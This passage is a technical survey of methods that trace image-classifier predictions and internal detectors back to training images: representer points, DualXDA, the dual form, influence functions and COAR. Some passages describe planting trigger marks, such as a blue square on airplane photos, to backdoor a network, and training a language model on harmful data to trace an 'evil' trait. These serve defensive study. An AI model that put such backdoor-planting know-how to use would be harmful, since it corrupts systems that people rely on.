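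This is a plausible explanation of why the antelope score was low, and someone looking at the 12 failures alone would probably not have found those four photographs. It is a weaker explanation of the mistake. The network classified the other 166 antelopes correctly, and if the four photographs lower the antelope score just as much for those, they cannot explain why the 12 were misclassified. They also do not explain why "deer" scored highest instead of "zebra" or "elephant". The direct test would be to relabel the four photographs, retrain, and count how many antelopes the network still classifies as deer.

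The method was appealing largely because it was fast. After a single refit of about 7 seconds, it took 0.10 seconds on average to score every CIFAR-10 training image for one test image, while influence functions took 267 seconds. On the animal photographs, the times were 0.19 and 173 seconds. Researchers have since found much faster ways to compute influence functions, so the size of this gap is out of date. Influence functions also gave every training image a value of exactly zero for over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so they could not rank the training images in those cases.

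### A shorter list, with heatmaps

The exact sum has a term for every training image, and few of the terms are exactly zero. *DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) gets a much shorter list by replacing the last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier trained to score the correct class at least 1 higher than every other class. Training images that exceed that margin have no effect on the weights. The images that do are called support vectors, and each class's weights are a weighted sum of their activations.

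Suppose a Labrador photograph scores 9 for "Labrador retriever" and 5 for its nearest rival, "beagle". Its lead of 4 exceeds the margin, so it contributes nothing to the weights. Another Labrador photograph scores 6 and 5.5, and its lead of 0.5 falls short of the margin. Its activations, multiplied by a constant $C$, are therefore added to the Labrador weights and subtracted from the beagle weights. Yolcu and colleagues show that this is the formula of Yeh and colleagues with a different loss. In Yeh and colleagues' version, the factor $y_{ic} - p_{ic}$ shrinks gradually as the network improves on an image. With the new loss, the factor is either zero or its full value, except for images exactly on the margin.

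The user-chosen constant $C$ controls the length of the list. On a later version of the animal collection, with $C$ set to 0.1, 0.1% of the training images accounted for all of the attribution. Yolcu and colleagues also tried shortening Yeh and colleagues' list by keeping only its largest coefficients. The resulting layer quickly diverged from the original, though less on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets. A few top representer points can therefore be a misleading summary of a weight, because the many small shares together contribute much of it.

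The short list is a property of the support vector machine, and its contents depend on $C$, so it does not show that the original weight came from only a few images. In one test, Yolcu and colleagues marked some training images of one class with a small box or a frame, so that the network learned to use the mark as a shortcut. They then checked whether the method traced the resulting mistakes to the marked images. On handwritten digits, it failed at the three values of $C$ used in the main comparison but succeeded perfectly at a value ten thousand times smaller than the smallest of them. Someone investigating an unknown shortcut would not know which value to choose.

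Yolcu and colleagues also link attribution to counterfactual influence. According to their proof, if one gives a training image slightly less weight and refits the support vector machine, the change in a class's score matches the image's attribution, provided that the image is not exactly on the margin. They appear to overlook other images that are on the margin, whose coefficients can adjust and offset part of the change.

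The second part of the method explains why a training image matters. Yolcu and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation to trace a training image's contribution to a class score back to the pixels of both the test photograph and the training photograph, which gives two heatmaps for each pair. Yeh and colleagues had already split a heatmap of the test photograph into one map per training image. They found that the map for a zebra highlighted the head most when the training photograph showed a zebra's face clearly.

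In one example, the network correctly classified a photograph as a wolf. An ordinary heatmap showed that the ears, the fur and parts of the background supported "wolf", but the eyes and snout counted against it. The training images explain why. The strongest supporting images showed wolves in grassy or leafy places, while the strongest opposing images all showed foxes, with heatmaps concentrated on the eyes and snout. Some wolves with clearly visible faces did make the snout count in favour of "wolf", but the foxes outweighed them. This comes close to what Olah and colleagues wanted in 2018, since it connects a visual pattern, its effect on a class and the training images behind that effect, but it does so for regions of pixels rather than for a chosen detector.

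Yolcu and colleagues tested the heatmaps by erasing parts of a handwritten 2. Of its five most important training images, three had a similar upper arc and two did not. Erasing the arc reduced the attributions of the first three by about 67% and those of the other two by about 51%. Erasing the base instead reduced them by about 60% and 70%, respectively. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are modest and come from one handwritten digit.

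### Where the shares can mislead

All of these shares describe a refitted layer. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, object that the refitted network can disagree with the original. They avoid the refit by estimating how far the original weights are from a stationary point. Yolcu and colleagues later compared original and refitted layers on three datasets and found high similarity in weights, logits and predictions, both for representer points and for their own method. A few individual weights could still differ a lot even when the layers are similar overall. Comparing a connecting weight's original and refitted values before splitting it is an easy way to check.

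A more serious complaint is that the rankings depend too little on the test image. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, gradient-based methods, including representer points, tend to give the highest scores to the training images with the largest losses. As a result, all test images of a class get nearly the same top list. In the formula, this can happen because the coefficient $\alpha_{ic}$ can vary widely between training images but does not depend on the test image. A photograph of a Labrador with a probability of 0.10 for its own label has a coefficient 90 times as large as one with a probability of 0.99, so the second photograph would have to be more than 90 times as similar to the test image to outrank the first. Activations in most classifiers are never negative, and similarities between photographs of dogs are unlikely to vary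 that much.

This may also be why the same four photographs turned up for all 12 antelopes. An elephant photograph full of antelopes would likely have a large coefficient, so it would rank high for almost any antelope.

Using a support vector machine reduces the problem but does not remove it. Yolcu and colleagues merged pairs of dissimilar classes, trained a network on the merged classes, and checked whether the top five training images for a test photograph showed the same kind of animal or the other kind that shared its label. On the animal photographs, their method scored between 0.45 and 0.70 depending on $C$, and no method they tested exceeded 0.8. Even at their method's best setting, about three in ten of the top images had the right label but showed the wrong kind of animal.

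The decomposition also treats the detectors as fixed. The finished floppy-ear detector does not fire on the brown leather handbag, so $f_{ij}$ is close to zero, and so is the handbag's share of every connecting weight from that detector. A run-based sum would include the handbag's early effect on the connecting weight, but would still miss its effect on the detector, which came through weights in earlier layers. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* says it is unclear how representer points could capture influence through lower layers, where a stationary point is harder to reach, although Yeh and colleagues state that their theorem also applies to hidden layers.

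### From a weight to an effect

Even if a weight is divided perfectly among training images, it may misrepresent how much a feature affects a class. Suppose two detectors in the last hidden layer both fire on floppy ears, with weights of +2.0 and −1.4 to "Labrador retriever". On a photograph that gives both an activation of 1, floppy ears add only 0.6 to the logit. Splitting the +2.0 among training images would explain a larger effect than floppy ears have. Switching off the first detector alone would lower the logit by 2.0, but switching off both would lower it by only 0.6, so removing one detector does not measure the effect of the feature. An L2 penalty discourages such opposing pairs but does not rule them out, because two ear detectors rarely fire on exactly the same photographs.

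In earlier layers, no single weight connects a detector to a class, so the direct approach is to switch detectors off and measure the effect, which is called ablation. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduces an ablation method called COAR (component attribution via regression). For an ImageNet ResNet-50, the components are its 22,720 convolutional filters, each of which produces one channel. COAR sets a random 5% of the filters to zero, runs a photograph through the network, and records the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. After 100,000 such trials, a linear regression estimates how much each filter adds to the margin on that photograph.

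Shah and colleagues then predicted the margin for new random sets of ablated filters by adding up the estimates. The predicted and actual margins had an average correlation of 0.65. The correlation fell to 0.34 when they ablated filters one at a time and added up those effects, and to 0.17 when they used a gradient approximation. The gap between the first two suggests that a filter's effect depends heavily on which other filters are ablated, as with the two ear detectors. The gap was smaller on a vision transformer, a different type of network, where the correlations were 0.76 and 0.65.

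These estimates rely on ablating filters, or setting them to zero. Shah and colleagues caution that this is not equivalent to removing them, because it gives later layers unusual inputs that did not occur in training. The estimates also describe what a filter adds when about a twentieth of the network is ablated, which may differ from what it adds in the intact network. Still, they were good enough to guide precise changes, such as ablating eight filters to cut accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged.

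In one experiment that did connect training images to filters, Shah and colleagues added a blue square to half of the airplane photographs in CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset. The network learned to treat the square as a sign of an airplane, and its accuracy on test images fell from 89% to 37% when the square was added to them. Using COAR on ten pairs of images with and without the square, they found 25 filters whose ablation restored accuracy on images with the square to 84%. They knew which training images were responsible because they had added the squares themselves. COAR identified the filters but would not have traced them back to the airplane photographs.

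## Splitting a detector's activation into training images

A detector's contribution to a class is its activation times the weight connecting it to that class, and representer points divide only the weight among training images. The activation also depends on the training images. A floppy-ear detector fires on a new photograph because of its incoming weights, which connect it to the previous layer, and training changed those weights one image at a time. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) used this fact in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* to write a layer's output as a sum over everything that entered the layer during training. Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer published the mathematics in 1964 for the perceptron, an early single-layer classifier, and Irie and colleagues applied it to each layer of a deeper network.

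### One term for each use of an image

Let $x_t$ be the list of numbers entering a layer when the network processes a training image at step $t$. Gradient descent changes the incoming weights of detector $j$ by $e_{tj} x_t$. Here $e_{tj}$ is minus the learning rate times the rate at which the loss rises with the detector's value. For the whole layer, the finished weights are

$$W = W_0 + \sum_t e_t x_t^{\top}$$

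where $W_0$ holds the starting weights. If a new photograph enters the layer as $x$, the value of detector $j$, before the network replaces negative values with zero, is

$$v_j(x) = (W_0 x)_j + \sum_t e_{tj}\,(x_t \cdot x).$$

As in the representer formula, the factor $x_t \cdot x$ measures how similar the two images' representations are at this layer. The factor $e_{tj}$ is the push that training on image $t$ gave the detector, positive if the step raised the detector's response and negative if it lowered it. The similarities are the same for every detector in a layer, so if a floppy-ear detector and a whisker detector in the same layer trace back to different training images, the difference must come from the pushes.

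In an invented example, a floppy-ear detector has two inputs, one for hanging shapes and one for fur, with starting weights of 0.5 and 0.1. The first training photograph is a spaniel with inputs of 1 and 2. Training pushes the detector up by adding 0.3 times each input to its weight, so the weights become 0.8 and 0.7. The second photograph is a brown leather handbag with inputs of 2 and 0. The detector's value is 1.6, which makes the network's answer worse, so training pushes the detector down by subtracting 0.4 times each input. The weights end at 0 and 0.7. On a test photograph of a Labrador with inputs of 2 and 1, the detector's value is 0.7, which divides as follows.

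| Source | Similarity to the Labrador | Push | Share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | | | +1.1 |
| Spaniel | 4 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Handbag | 4 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Total | | | 0.7 |

The finished detector's activation on the handbag is exactly 0, yet the handbag has the largest share of the three. Ranking by activation would therefore miss it, and ranking by similarity alone would tie it with the spaniel.

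Still, an image can have a share only if it made the detector fire at the step when training used it, even if the finished detector doesn't fire on it. When a detector's value on a training image is negative, the network sends zero onwards, so small changes in the value don't affect the loss and the push is zero.

In real training, convolution, momentum and weight decay all complicate the sum. In a convolutional network, each image supplies one term per grid position, and the similarities compare patches instead of whole images, so the formula could point to the ear in a training photograph. Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, carries part of each step's change over into later steps. At the usual setting of 0.9, this eventually multiplies an image's effect by about ten, or by less if the image came near the end of training. Weight decay can shrink early terms considerably. With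 a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, a term from 100,000 steps ago keeps only about 37% of its original size.

### Digits and clothes

Irie and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Their network had two hidden layers of 800 units each and reached 97% accuracy. They trained it by plain gradient descent for 3,000 steps of 128 images and recorded every input to each of its three layers of weights, which gave 384,000 stored inputs per layer. For each test digit, they computed its similarity to all 384,000 inputs and added up the similarities by class.

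Individual matches could be misleading. For one test image of a 6, some training images of zeros scored at least as high as the best sixes, although the sixes had the largest total. Irie and colleagues therefore checked across the whole test set how often the class with the largest total matched the correct label or the network's answer.

| Layer of weights | Network right: total matches the label | Network wrong: total matches the network's answer | Network wrong: total matches the label |
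|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
| Second | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Last | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

The first row is a baseline. The first layer receives raw pixels, so its similarities measure only how much the ink of two digits overlaps and don't depend on what the network learned. Pixel overlap alone identifies the right class for three quarters of the digits that the network classifies correctly, and it predicts about half of the network's mistakes. Only the further rise of about ten percentage points by the last layer can be due to what the network learned.

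In a second experiment, the same kind of network was trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST together. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. The two datasets shared the network's ten outputs, so one output stood for both the digit 9 and ankle boots. Accuracy was 97% on digits and 87% on clothes. For a test picture of an ankle boot, the best matches in the first layer were mostly other boots. In the last layer, the top three matches included handwritten digits, one of them a 9. This makes sense, since representing boots and nines similarly helps the network give them the same output. The images behind a late detector's firing may therefore look nothing like the test picture.

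In a third experiment, the network learned the digits first and then the clothes, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. It classified one clearly written 1 as a 3, which shares an output with dresses. In the last layer, dresses had the largest total similarity to that digit. Deleting every term in the formula that came from clothes would leave exactly the weights the network had after learning the digits, which would restore its earlier accuracy.

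Irie and colleagues conclude that nothing is "forgotten" in such a system and that only retrieval can fail. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) repeat the point in *Key-value memory in the brain*, a review of theories of memory. This is true of the stored record, but the finished network contains only the total, and nobody can recover the separate terms from it.

All of these results concern the similarities. Irie and colleagues also multiplied each similarity by the overall size of the error vector $e_t$, but found no consistent trend, presumably because the size discards the signs. The size also pools all the detectors in a layer. Irie and colleagues never computed the sum for a single detector, which would need the individual pushes $e_{tj}$. The shares would add up, because the formula is exact. But we don't know from these experiments whether a person could make sense of the list for one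 detector, or whether a few images would make up most of the sum or it would be spread over thousands of tiny terms.

Leaving out the pushes could matter a lot because, late in training, the network classifies most digits well, so their pushes are close to zero, but their similarities still count in full towards the totals. Irie and colleagues show a picture of a sandal that the network classified correctly even though another class had the largest total. The images they used were also very simple. They considered CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but left it out because their small networks did not get above 50% accuracy on it.

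### Images that shaped the earlier layers

The formula takes $x_t$ and $x$ as given, but in every layer except the first, both depend on earlier layers that were also learning. The similarity therefore compares a training image as the network represented it at step $t$ with a test photograph as the finished network represents it. If one of the floppy-ear detector's inputs responded to lawns early in training and to fur by the end, a lawn photograph used early in training would count as similar to a furry dog. The sum would still be exact, but the similarity would not mean that any single version of the network represents the two images alike.

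The formula also gives training images no credit for shaping the detector's inputs. For example, the floppy-ear detector depends on a fur unit that photographs of cats may have largely trained. Those photographs appear in the floppy-ear detector's sum only through the changes they made to that detector's own incoming weights, which may be small or negative. Their effect on the fur unit is contained in $x$.

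Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, provide a decomposition that includes the earlier layers. For the activation $a(x)$ of a hidden detector on photograph $x$, it has the form

$$a_{\text{end}}(x) = a_{\text{start}}(x) + \sum_s \sum_k G_s(x) \cdot \Delta_s(k) + \sum_s G_s(x) \cdot D_s.$$

Here $\Delta_s(k)$ is the change that training image $k$ caused in all the network's weights at step $s$, including anything carried over by momentum, and $D_s$ is the change caused by weight decay. $G_s(x)$ is the rate at which the detector's activation on $x$ rises with each weight. This rate changes during a step because the activation is not linear in the weights, so Eichin and colleagues average it along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. The cat photographs now get credit for the fur unit because the sum covers the weights of every layer up to the detector.

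Eichin and colleagues approximated the average with 100 points per step. The sums then reproduced every classification by two small convolutional networks, one trained on MNIST digits and the other on CIFAR-10 cats and dogs. These checks covered only the networks' final outputs. The formula has been proved for hidden activations but not tested on them, so it too has never produced a list of images for a detector.

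The decomposition still involves choices about how to assign credit. If the cat photographs changed how the network reacted to a later spaniel, the spaniel still gets all the credit for the step it caused. The method also covers the optimiser AdamW, which divides each weight's change by a running measure of recent gradients. That measure depends on many images, but the decomposition treats it as fixed.

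The shares also predict counterfactual influence poorly. Eichin and colleagues retrained the cat-and-dog network on random halves of its data and used the shares to predict the retrained networks' outputs. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was only 0.06, though two established attribution methods did no better, at 0.05 each. They point out that the shares describe one training run, whereas this test concerns the average run.

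### Working from a finished network

The run-based sums need a record of training, so they cannot explain a downloaded network that lacks one, such as the GoogLeNet of the 2018 example. Yeh and colleagues suggest a way around this when they remark that their representer theorem applies to any hidden layer that replaces negative values with zero. One treats the hidden layer as the output of a shorter network and refits that layer as they refitted the last one, with its original activations as the targets.

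Their loss for this purpose leads to a simple formula. Let $h_i$ be the previous layer's activations on image $i$, $a_i$ the original detector's activation, and $\hat{a}_i$ that of its refitted stand-in. The stand-in's value on a new photograph $t$, before negative values become zero, is

$$\hat{v}(t) = \sum_i \frac{a_i - \hat{a}_i}{2\lambda n}\,(h_i \cdot h_t).$$

A training image gets a large positive share if it resembles the new photograph and the stand-in's activation on it is well below the original. These gaps in activation exist only because of the L2 penalty, since the original weights would match the targets perfectly. Without the gaps, all the shares would be zero.

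This explains the detector's present behaviour in terms of examples, and it needs no record of training. It explains very little about the detector's origin, because the formula includes neither the labels nor anything that happened during training. One could fit the stand-in to photographs the network had never seen, and those photographs would then receive the shares. Yeh and colleagues' own experiments all concern the last layer.

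If the network has reached a stationary point, the stand-in is unnecessary. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, start from the fact that the gradient is then zero in every layer, not just the last. With weight decay on every layer, the incoming weights of detector $j$ are

$$w_j = \frac{1}{2\lambda n} \sum_i g_{ij}\, h_i$$

where $g_{ij}$ is minus the rate at which the loss on image $i$ rises with the detector's value. The labels matter here, because $g_{ij}$ comes from the network's real loss. But $g_{ij}$ is zero for any image on which the finished detector's value is negative, so an image that trained the detector not to respond can drop out of the sum altogether.

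Boix-Adsera and colleagues wanted to explain which patterns a layer learns to respond to, and they tested a consequence of this equation rather than splitting the activations of single detectors. They trained networks with five hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until convergence, then compared $W^{\top}W$, a matrix that pools all the detectors in a layer, with the value their theorem predicts. The two were highly correlated across layers. This supports the equation for small networks trained to convergence, but many classifiers stop training earlier, and the equation could be far off for an individual detector even if the pooled matrices agree.

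Nolting and colleagues (2026) come closer to tracing a single hidden direction. They trained a probe to read a gorilla's sex from the hidden activations of a network that recognises individual gorillas, then split the probe's weights among the training photographs. Photographs of blackbacks, maturing males that can be hard to tell from adult females, were four times as common among the images that made up most of the probe as in the training set. No single gorilla was essential, since removing all photographs of one gorilla and refitting the probe changed its score for separating the sexes (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) by at most 0.016. For some gorillas, the removal improved the score.

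The same experiment shows how much such a split can miss. The researchers built their network by further training DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. A probe could predict sex from DINOv3 about as well before the gorilla training as after it, so the photographs that gave the network this ability are probably in DINOv3's original training set. The split would never find them because it can only divide the probe among the photographs used to fit it.

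### Reducing the storage

Irie and colleagues' MNIST record contained roughly 920 million numbers for a network with about 1.3 million weights. A full-sized classifier would need a far larger record. At four bytes per number, saving the activations of mixed4d, which are the inputs to the next layer, takes about 500 gigabytes for a single pass through ImageNet, and training makes many passes.

If training is exactly reproducible, one can train twice instead of storing the record. The first run produces the finished network, which gives $x$ for the test photographs. The second run computes each similarity when it reaches the training image and keeps only the totals and the highest scores. Irie and colleagues proposed this but did not try it. But one has to choose the test photographs before the second run, and new ones require another run.

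Recent tools, mostly for language models, save space by using the structure that makes the dual form possible. One image's gradient for a layer is the product of an error vector and an input vector. For a layer of 800 by 800 weights, the full gradient has 640,000 numbers, but the two vectors have only 1,600 between them. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) compares the gradients of two examples $i$ and $k$ without ever writing them out, since

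$$\text{gradient}_i \cdot \text{gradient}_k = (e_i \cdot e_k)(x_i \cdot x_k)$$

apart from a constant that depends on the learning rate. *dattri-LLM* (2026) uses the same identity but switches to full gradients in layers where that is cheaper. *LoRIF* (2026) compresses the gradients first and then stores low-rank factors of the result, which take less space still. *Traceprop* (2026) collects its record during a single training run and keeps only compressed sketches, though it tracks only small sets of extra weights added to an existing model.

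The factor $e_i \cdot e_k$ adds up the effects on all the detectors in a layer, so these comparisons do not isolate any one detector. They should be easy to adapt, though. Replacing the test example's error vector with a vector that has 1 for the chosen detector and 0 for the rest changes the product to $e_{ij}(x_i \cdot x)$, which is that detector's term in the dual form. Compressing the error vectors would make the result less precise because it mixes neighbouring detectors together.

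## Estimating a training image's influence with gradients

Influence functions use the finished network's gradients to estimate how the network would change if a given image were left out of training. An exact decomposition does not show this change, and measuring it directly requires retraining the network once for each image. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for linear models and small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks.

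### Giving one image slightly more weight

Let $\theta$ stand for all the network's weights, $L_i(\theta)$ for the loss on training image $i$, and $R(\theta)$ for the average loss over all $n$ training images, including any penalty on large weights. Assume for now that training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise $R$. Koh and Liang ask where the minimum would move if image $i$ counted slightly more. The new weights $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimise

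$$R(\theta) + \epsilon L_i(\theta)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L_i(\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Write $\Delta$ for the movement $\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$. Since $\nabla R$ is zero at the old minimum, it is about $H\Delta$ at the new one. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $R$. Each entry is the rate at which the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves. Solving for the movement gives

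$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla L_i(\hat\theta).$$

Any quantity $q$ that depends smoothly on the weights then changes by about $\nabla q \cdot \Delta$. Dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence of image $i$ on $q$:

$$I_i(q) = \frac{dq}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla q^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L_i.$$

A positive influence means that giving the image more weight would raise $q$. Removing the image means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$, which changes $q$ by about $-I_i(q)/n$.

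The sign of an influence score often causes confusion in this literature. Koh and Liang mostly use the loss on a test image as $q$, so a helpful training image has a negative influence. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text, reverses the sign so that positive scores mark examples that support the prediction. If $q$ is a logit or an activation, the sign doesn't need to be reversed.

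The beagle in the two-photograph example shows what the Hessian does. With a single weight, the Hessian is one number, and at the stationary point of 0.224 it is 1.10. The penalty contributes 0.50 of this, the Labrador photograph 0.48 and the beagle photograph 0.12. The loss on the beagle has a gradient of 0.556, so the beagle's influence on the weight is −0.556/1.10, or −0.506. Removing one of two images corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of −1/2, so the predicted rise in the weight is 0.253. The true rise is 0.297. The constituting share divides the same gradient by the penalty's 0.50 alone, which ignores how the gradient of the loss on the Labrador photograph changes with the weight.

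Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. They trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and compared the full formula with a version without the Hessian. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian every training 7 appeared to help the classifier recognise a given test 7. With the Hessian, many training 7s turned out to be harmful, because they looked so different from the test image that they made it seem less like a 7. Activations in the last hidden layer are never negative either, so without the Hessian every Labrador photograph would appear to raise the Labrador logit, however unusual the dog.

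A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to invert directly. Koh and Liang instead approximate $H^{-1}\nabla q$, using a fast way to multiply the Hessian by a vector without writing the Hessian out. They then compare the result with each training image's gradient. The approximation is the slow step, but they do it only once for each $q$ rather than once for each training image.

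### One formula for each of the three questions

Koh and Liang's derivation works for any smooth function of the weights, so we only need to choose a $q$ for each of Olah and colleagues' three questions. For a test photograph $t$, a detector $k$ in the last hidden layer and a class $c$, the formulas are as follows.

| Question | Quantity $q$ | Influence of training image $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| What influenced the classification? | $z_c(t)$ | $-\nabla z_c(t)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L_i$ |
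| What influenced the firing? | $a_k(t)$ | $-\nabla a_k(t)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L_i$ |
| What influenced the contribution? | $a_k(t)\,w_{k,c}$ | $a_k(t)\, I_i(w_{k,c}) + w_{k,c}\, I_i(a_k(t))$ |

The last row is the product rule from calculus. A training image can change a contribution by changing the connecting weight or the activation. A change to the weight matters more when the detector fires strongly, and a change to the activation matters more when the weight is large. The image's influence on the weight is the same for every test photograph, but its influence on the activation varies between photographs.

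Take the earlier connecting weight of 0.269 and a test photograph with an activation of 3. Suppose that giving more weight to some photograph of a beagle would shift the connecting weight by −0.02 and the activation by +0.1. The contribution then changes by about

$$3 \times (-0.02) + 0.269 \times 0.1 = -0.060 + 0.027 = -0.033.$$

The beagle strengthens the detector but weakens its link to "Labrador retriever", and the second effect is larger. (Multiplying the new values gives −0.035, which differs from the formula's estimate because the formula ignores the product of the two shifts.) If the connecting weight were above 0.6, the same two shifts would raise the contribution. A list of the images that most strengthen the detector could therefore include some that lower the Labrador score through that detector.

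It may be safer to report a training image's influence on the contribution, which is the activation times the connecting weight, than on either factor alone. In a network that replaces negative values with zero, doubling a detector's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights changes neither this product nor the network's outputs. The training images alone therefore can't determine how large the activation or the connecting weight should be, and how an image's influence is divided between them depends partly on penalties such as weight decay.

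For a detector in mixed4d, the product rule still applies at each grid position, but a gradient replaces the connecting weight. A training image's influence now depends on how it would change that gradient, which in turn depends on all the later layers. Software can compute this change, but the gradient jumps whenever a later unit switches on or off, and a formula for small changes misses the jumps.

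All of this follows from Koh and Liang's formula by ordinary calculus. It is unclear whether anyone has measured the two terms for a detector in an image classifier, and the closest published experiments measure other things. In one of these, Koh and Liang froze every layer except the last in Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, and trained that layer on 900 ImageNet photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. Since the detectors could not change, the activation term was exactly zero. Each training image's influence on a logit was therefore the sum, over all detectors, of the detector's activation times the change in its connecting weight, plus any change in the class's constant. Koh and Liang could have calculated each detector's contribution, but they reported only totals for the test loss.

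Those totals were still surprising. For one test photograph of a fish, some of the most helpful training images were dogs that the network represented very differently from the fish. Koh and Liang also tried a classifier that compares raw pixels. For that classifier, fish images with similar pixels mostly helped and dogs mostly hurt. A search for images that resemble the test photograph would have found few of the helpful dogs. A breakdown by detector might have explained why the dogs helped, for instance by showing that they had lowered the weight of some background detector that fires on photographs of both animals.

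### Replacing the test loss with a hidden activation

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, were among those who estimated a training image's influence on a network's hidden activations instead of its answer. They studied networks trained without labels, such as autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a list of activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers often keep only the encoder, so they want to know which training images shaped it.

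Crabbé and van der Schaar's first method keeps the influence function for the loss but takes gradients only with respect to the encoder's weights. This removes the decoder's part of the change, but $q$ is still the loss on the test image, so the score does not show whether any particular activation would go up or down. Their second method does not use the loss. It finds training images whose activations resemble those of the test image, either by taking the nearest ones or by finding a mixture of training images that reproduces the test image's activations. Both methods deliberately treat the list of activations as a whole, because in a network without labels there is no obvious reason to pick one activation over another, whereas a question about a floppy-ear detector is already about a particular activation.

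To check the scores, they tested how often the highest- and lowest-scoring training images belonged to the same class as the test image. The highest-scoring images did so much more often, both for an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits and for a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The similarity methods usually did better than the gradient methods. But a test of shared class favours similarity methods by design, and is weak evidence of what would happen if an image were left out of training.

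Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared four networks trained on the same digits for different tasks, such as removing noise, filling in missing parts and classifying. Between networks, heatmaps of the important pixels correlated at 0.31 to 0.44, but the scores for training images correlated at only 0.06 to 0.12. Part of the gap may come from the scoring method, which gives zero to every training image except the few nearest ones, so two slightly different lists of neighbours can look unrelated. Still, a detector found in one network may not have the same sources as its counterpart in another.

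Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, do use a single internal direction as the target, though in language models. They wanted to find the training examples that give a model a trait such as "evil". Influence functions for one test answer tended to return examples that shared its surface details. Kowal and colleagues therefore choose a direction $v$ in a layer's activations, which comes either from a probe or from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many directions of which only a few are active at once. They then set $q$ to $v \cdot a(t)$, the strength of the model's activations along that direction. If $v$ has a 1 for one channel and 0 for the others, this is the formula for the firing of a detector. (Their published formula leaves out the minus sign, so anyone who reuses it should check which way the scores point.)

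The full formula is slow, so Kowal and colleagues derive faster versions by dropping one part after another. They timed some of the versions on 1,000 training examples.

| Version | What it drops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | | 1,170 s |
| Replace the Hessian with the identity | The resistance of other training examples | not reported |
| Keep only the gradient of the loss along $v$ | The test example, and how much the two examples rely on the same weights | not reported |
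| Projection Difference: activation along $v$ on the training answer minus activation on the model's own answer | The gradient itself | 142 s |
| Vector Filter: activation along $v$ on the training answer | What the model would have answered already | 57 s |

The last version is about 20 times as fast as the first. The times for the influence scores exclude approximating the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger.

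For an image classifier, the Vector Filter ranks training images by activation. Top-activating images are a very rough approximation to influential ones, because this ranking omits several parts of the influence score. Replacing the Hessian with the identity and counting only the detector's own incoming weights reduces the score to a push times a similarity. This product is like a term in the dual form, except that both factors are measured in the finished network. The next version drops the similarity and keeps the push. The Vector Filter then drops the push, so it can't distinguish an image that strengthens the detector from one that weakens it. Projection Difference has no direct counterpart in a classifier, because a photograph produces the same activations whatever its label.

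Kowal and colleagues compared the methods by removing the highest-scoring examples, retraining, and having a language model rate how evil the retrained model was. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, and Concept Influence worked best on all four. The Vector Filter did well when the bad examples resembled evil, as with dangerous medical advice, but sometimes failed completely on school math problems with wrong answers. This makes sense because a wrong answer to a math problem doesn't look evil, even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse.

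On a real collection of conversations written by people, however, the Vector Filter, rather than the full method, gave the best balance between safety and ability. A model trained on only the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest had the same ability score as one trained on all the data (67), and its evil score was 0.8 instead of about 2.3. Activation may be enough when the harmful examples plainly show the trait. For a floppy-ear detector, it would probably find many of the dogs that strengthened the detector but miss images such as the handbag.

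Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, connect training examples, internal features and parts of images in models that take both pictures and text. They start with a training example's influence on the loss for a test example, and then split that influence among the features active on the training example. If $r_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ on the training example, its part is the activation times the rate at which the influence changes with it:

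$$A_j = r_j \, \frac{\partial I_i}{\partial r_j}.$$

To test whether the split identified features that matter, Yao and colleagues removed 256 features at a time from a Gemma model answering questions about photographs. Removing the features ranked highest by influence changed 38.3% of its answers, while removing those ranked highest by activation changed 8.3%. This is good evidence that activation alone is a poor guide to which features matter for an answer. The method shows which features carried an image's influence on the answer, but not which images influenced a feature. It also takes gradients only for the layers after the features, so it leaves out an image's contribution to creating them.

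### Finding the influential part of a training image

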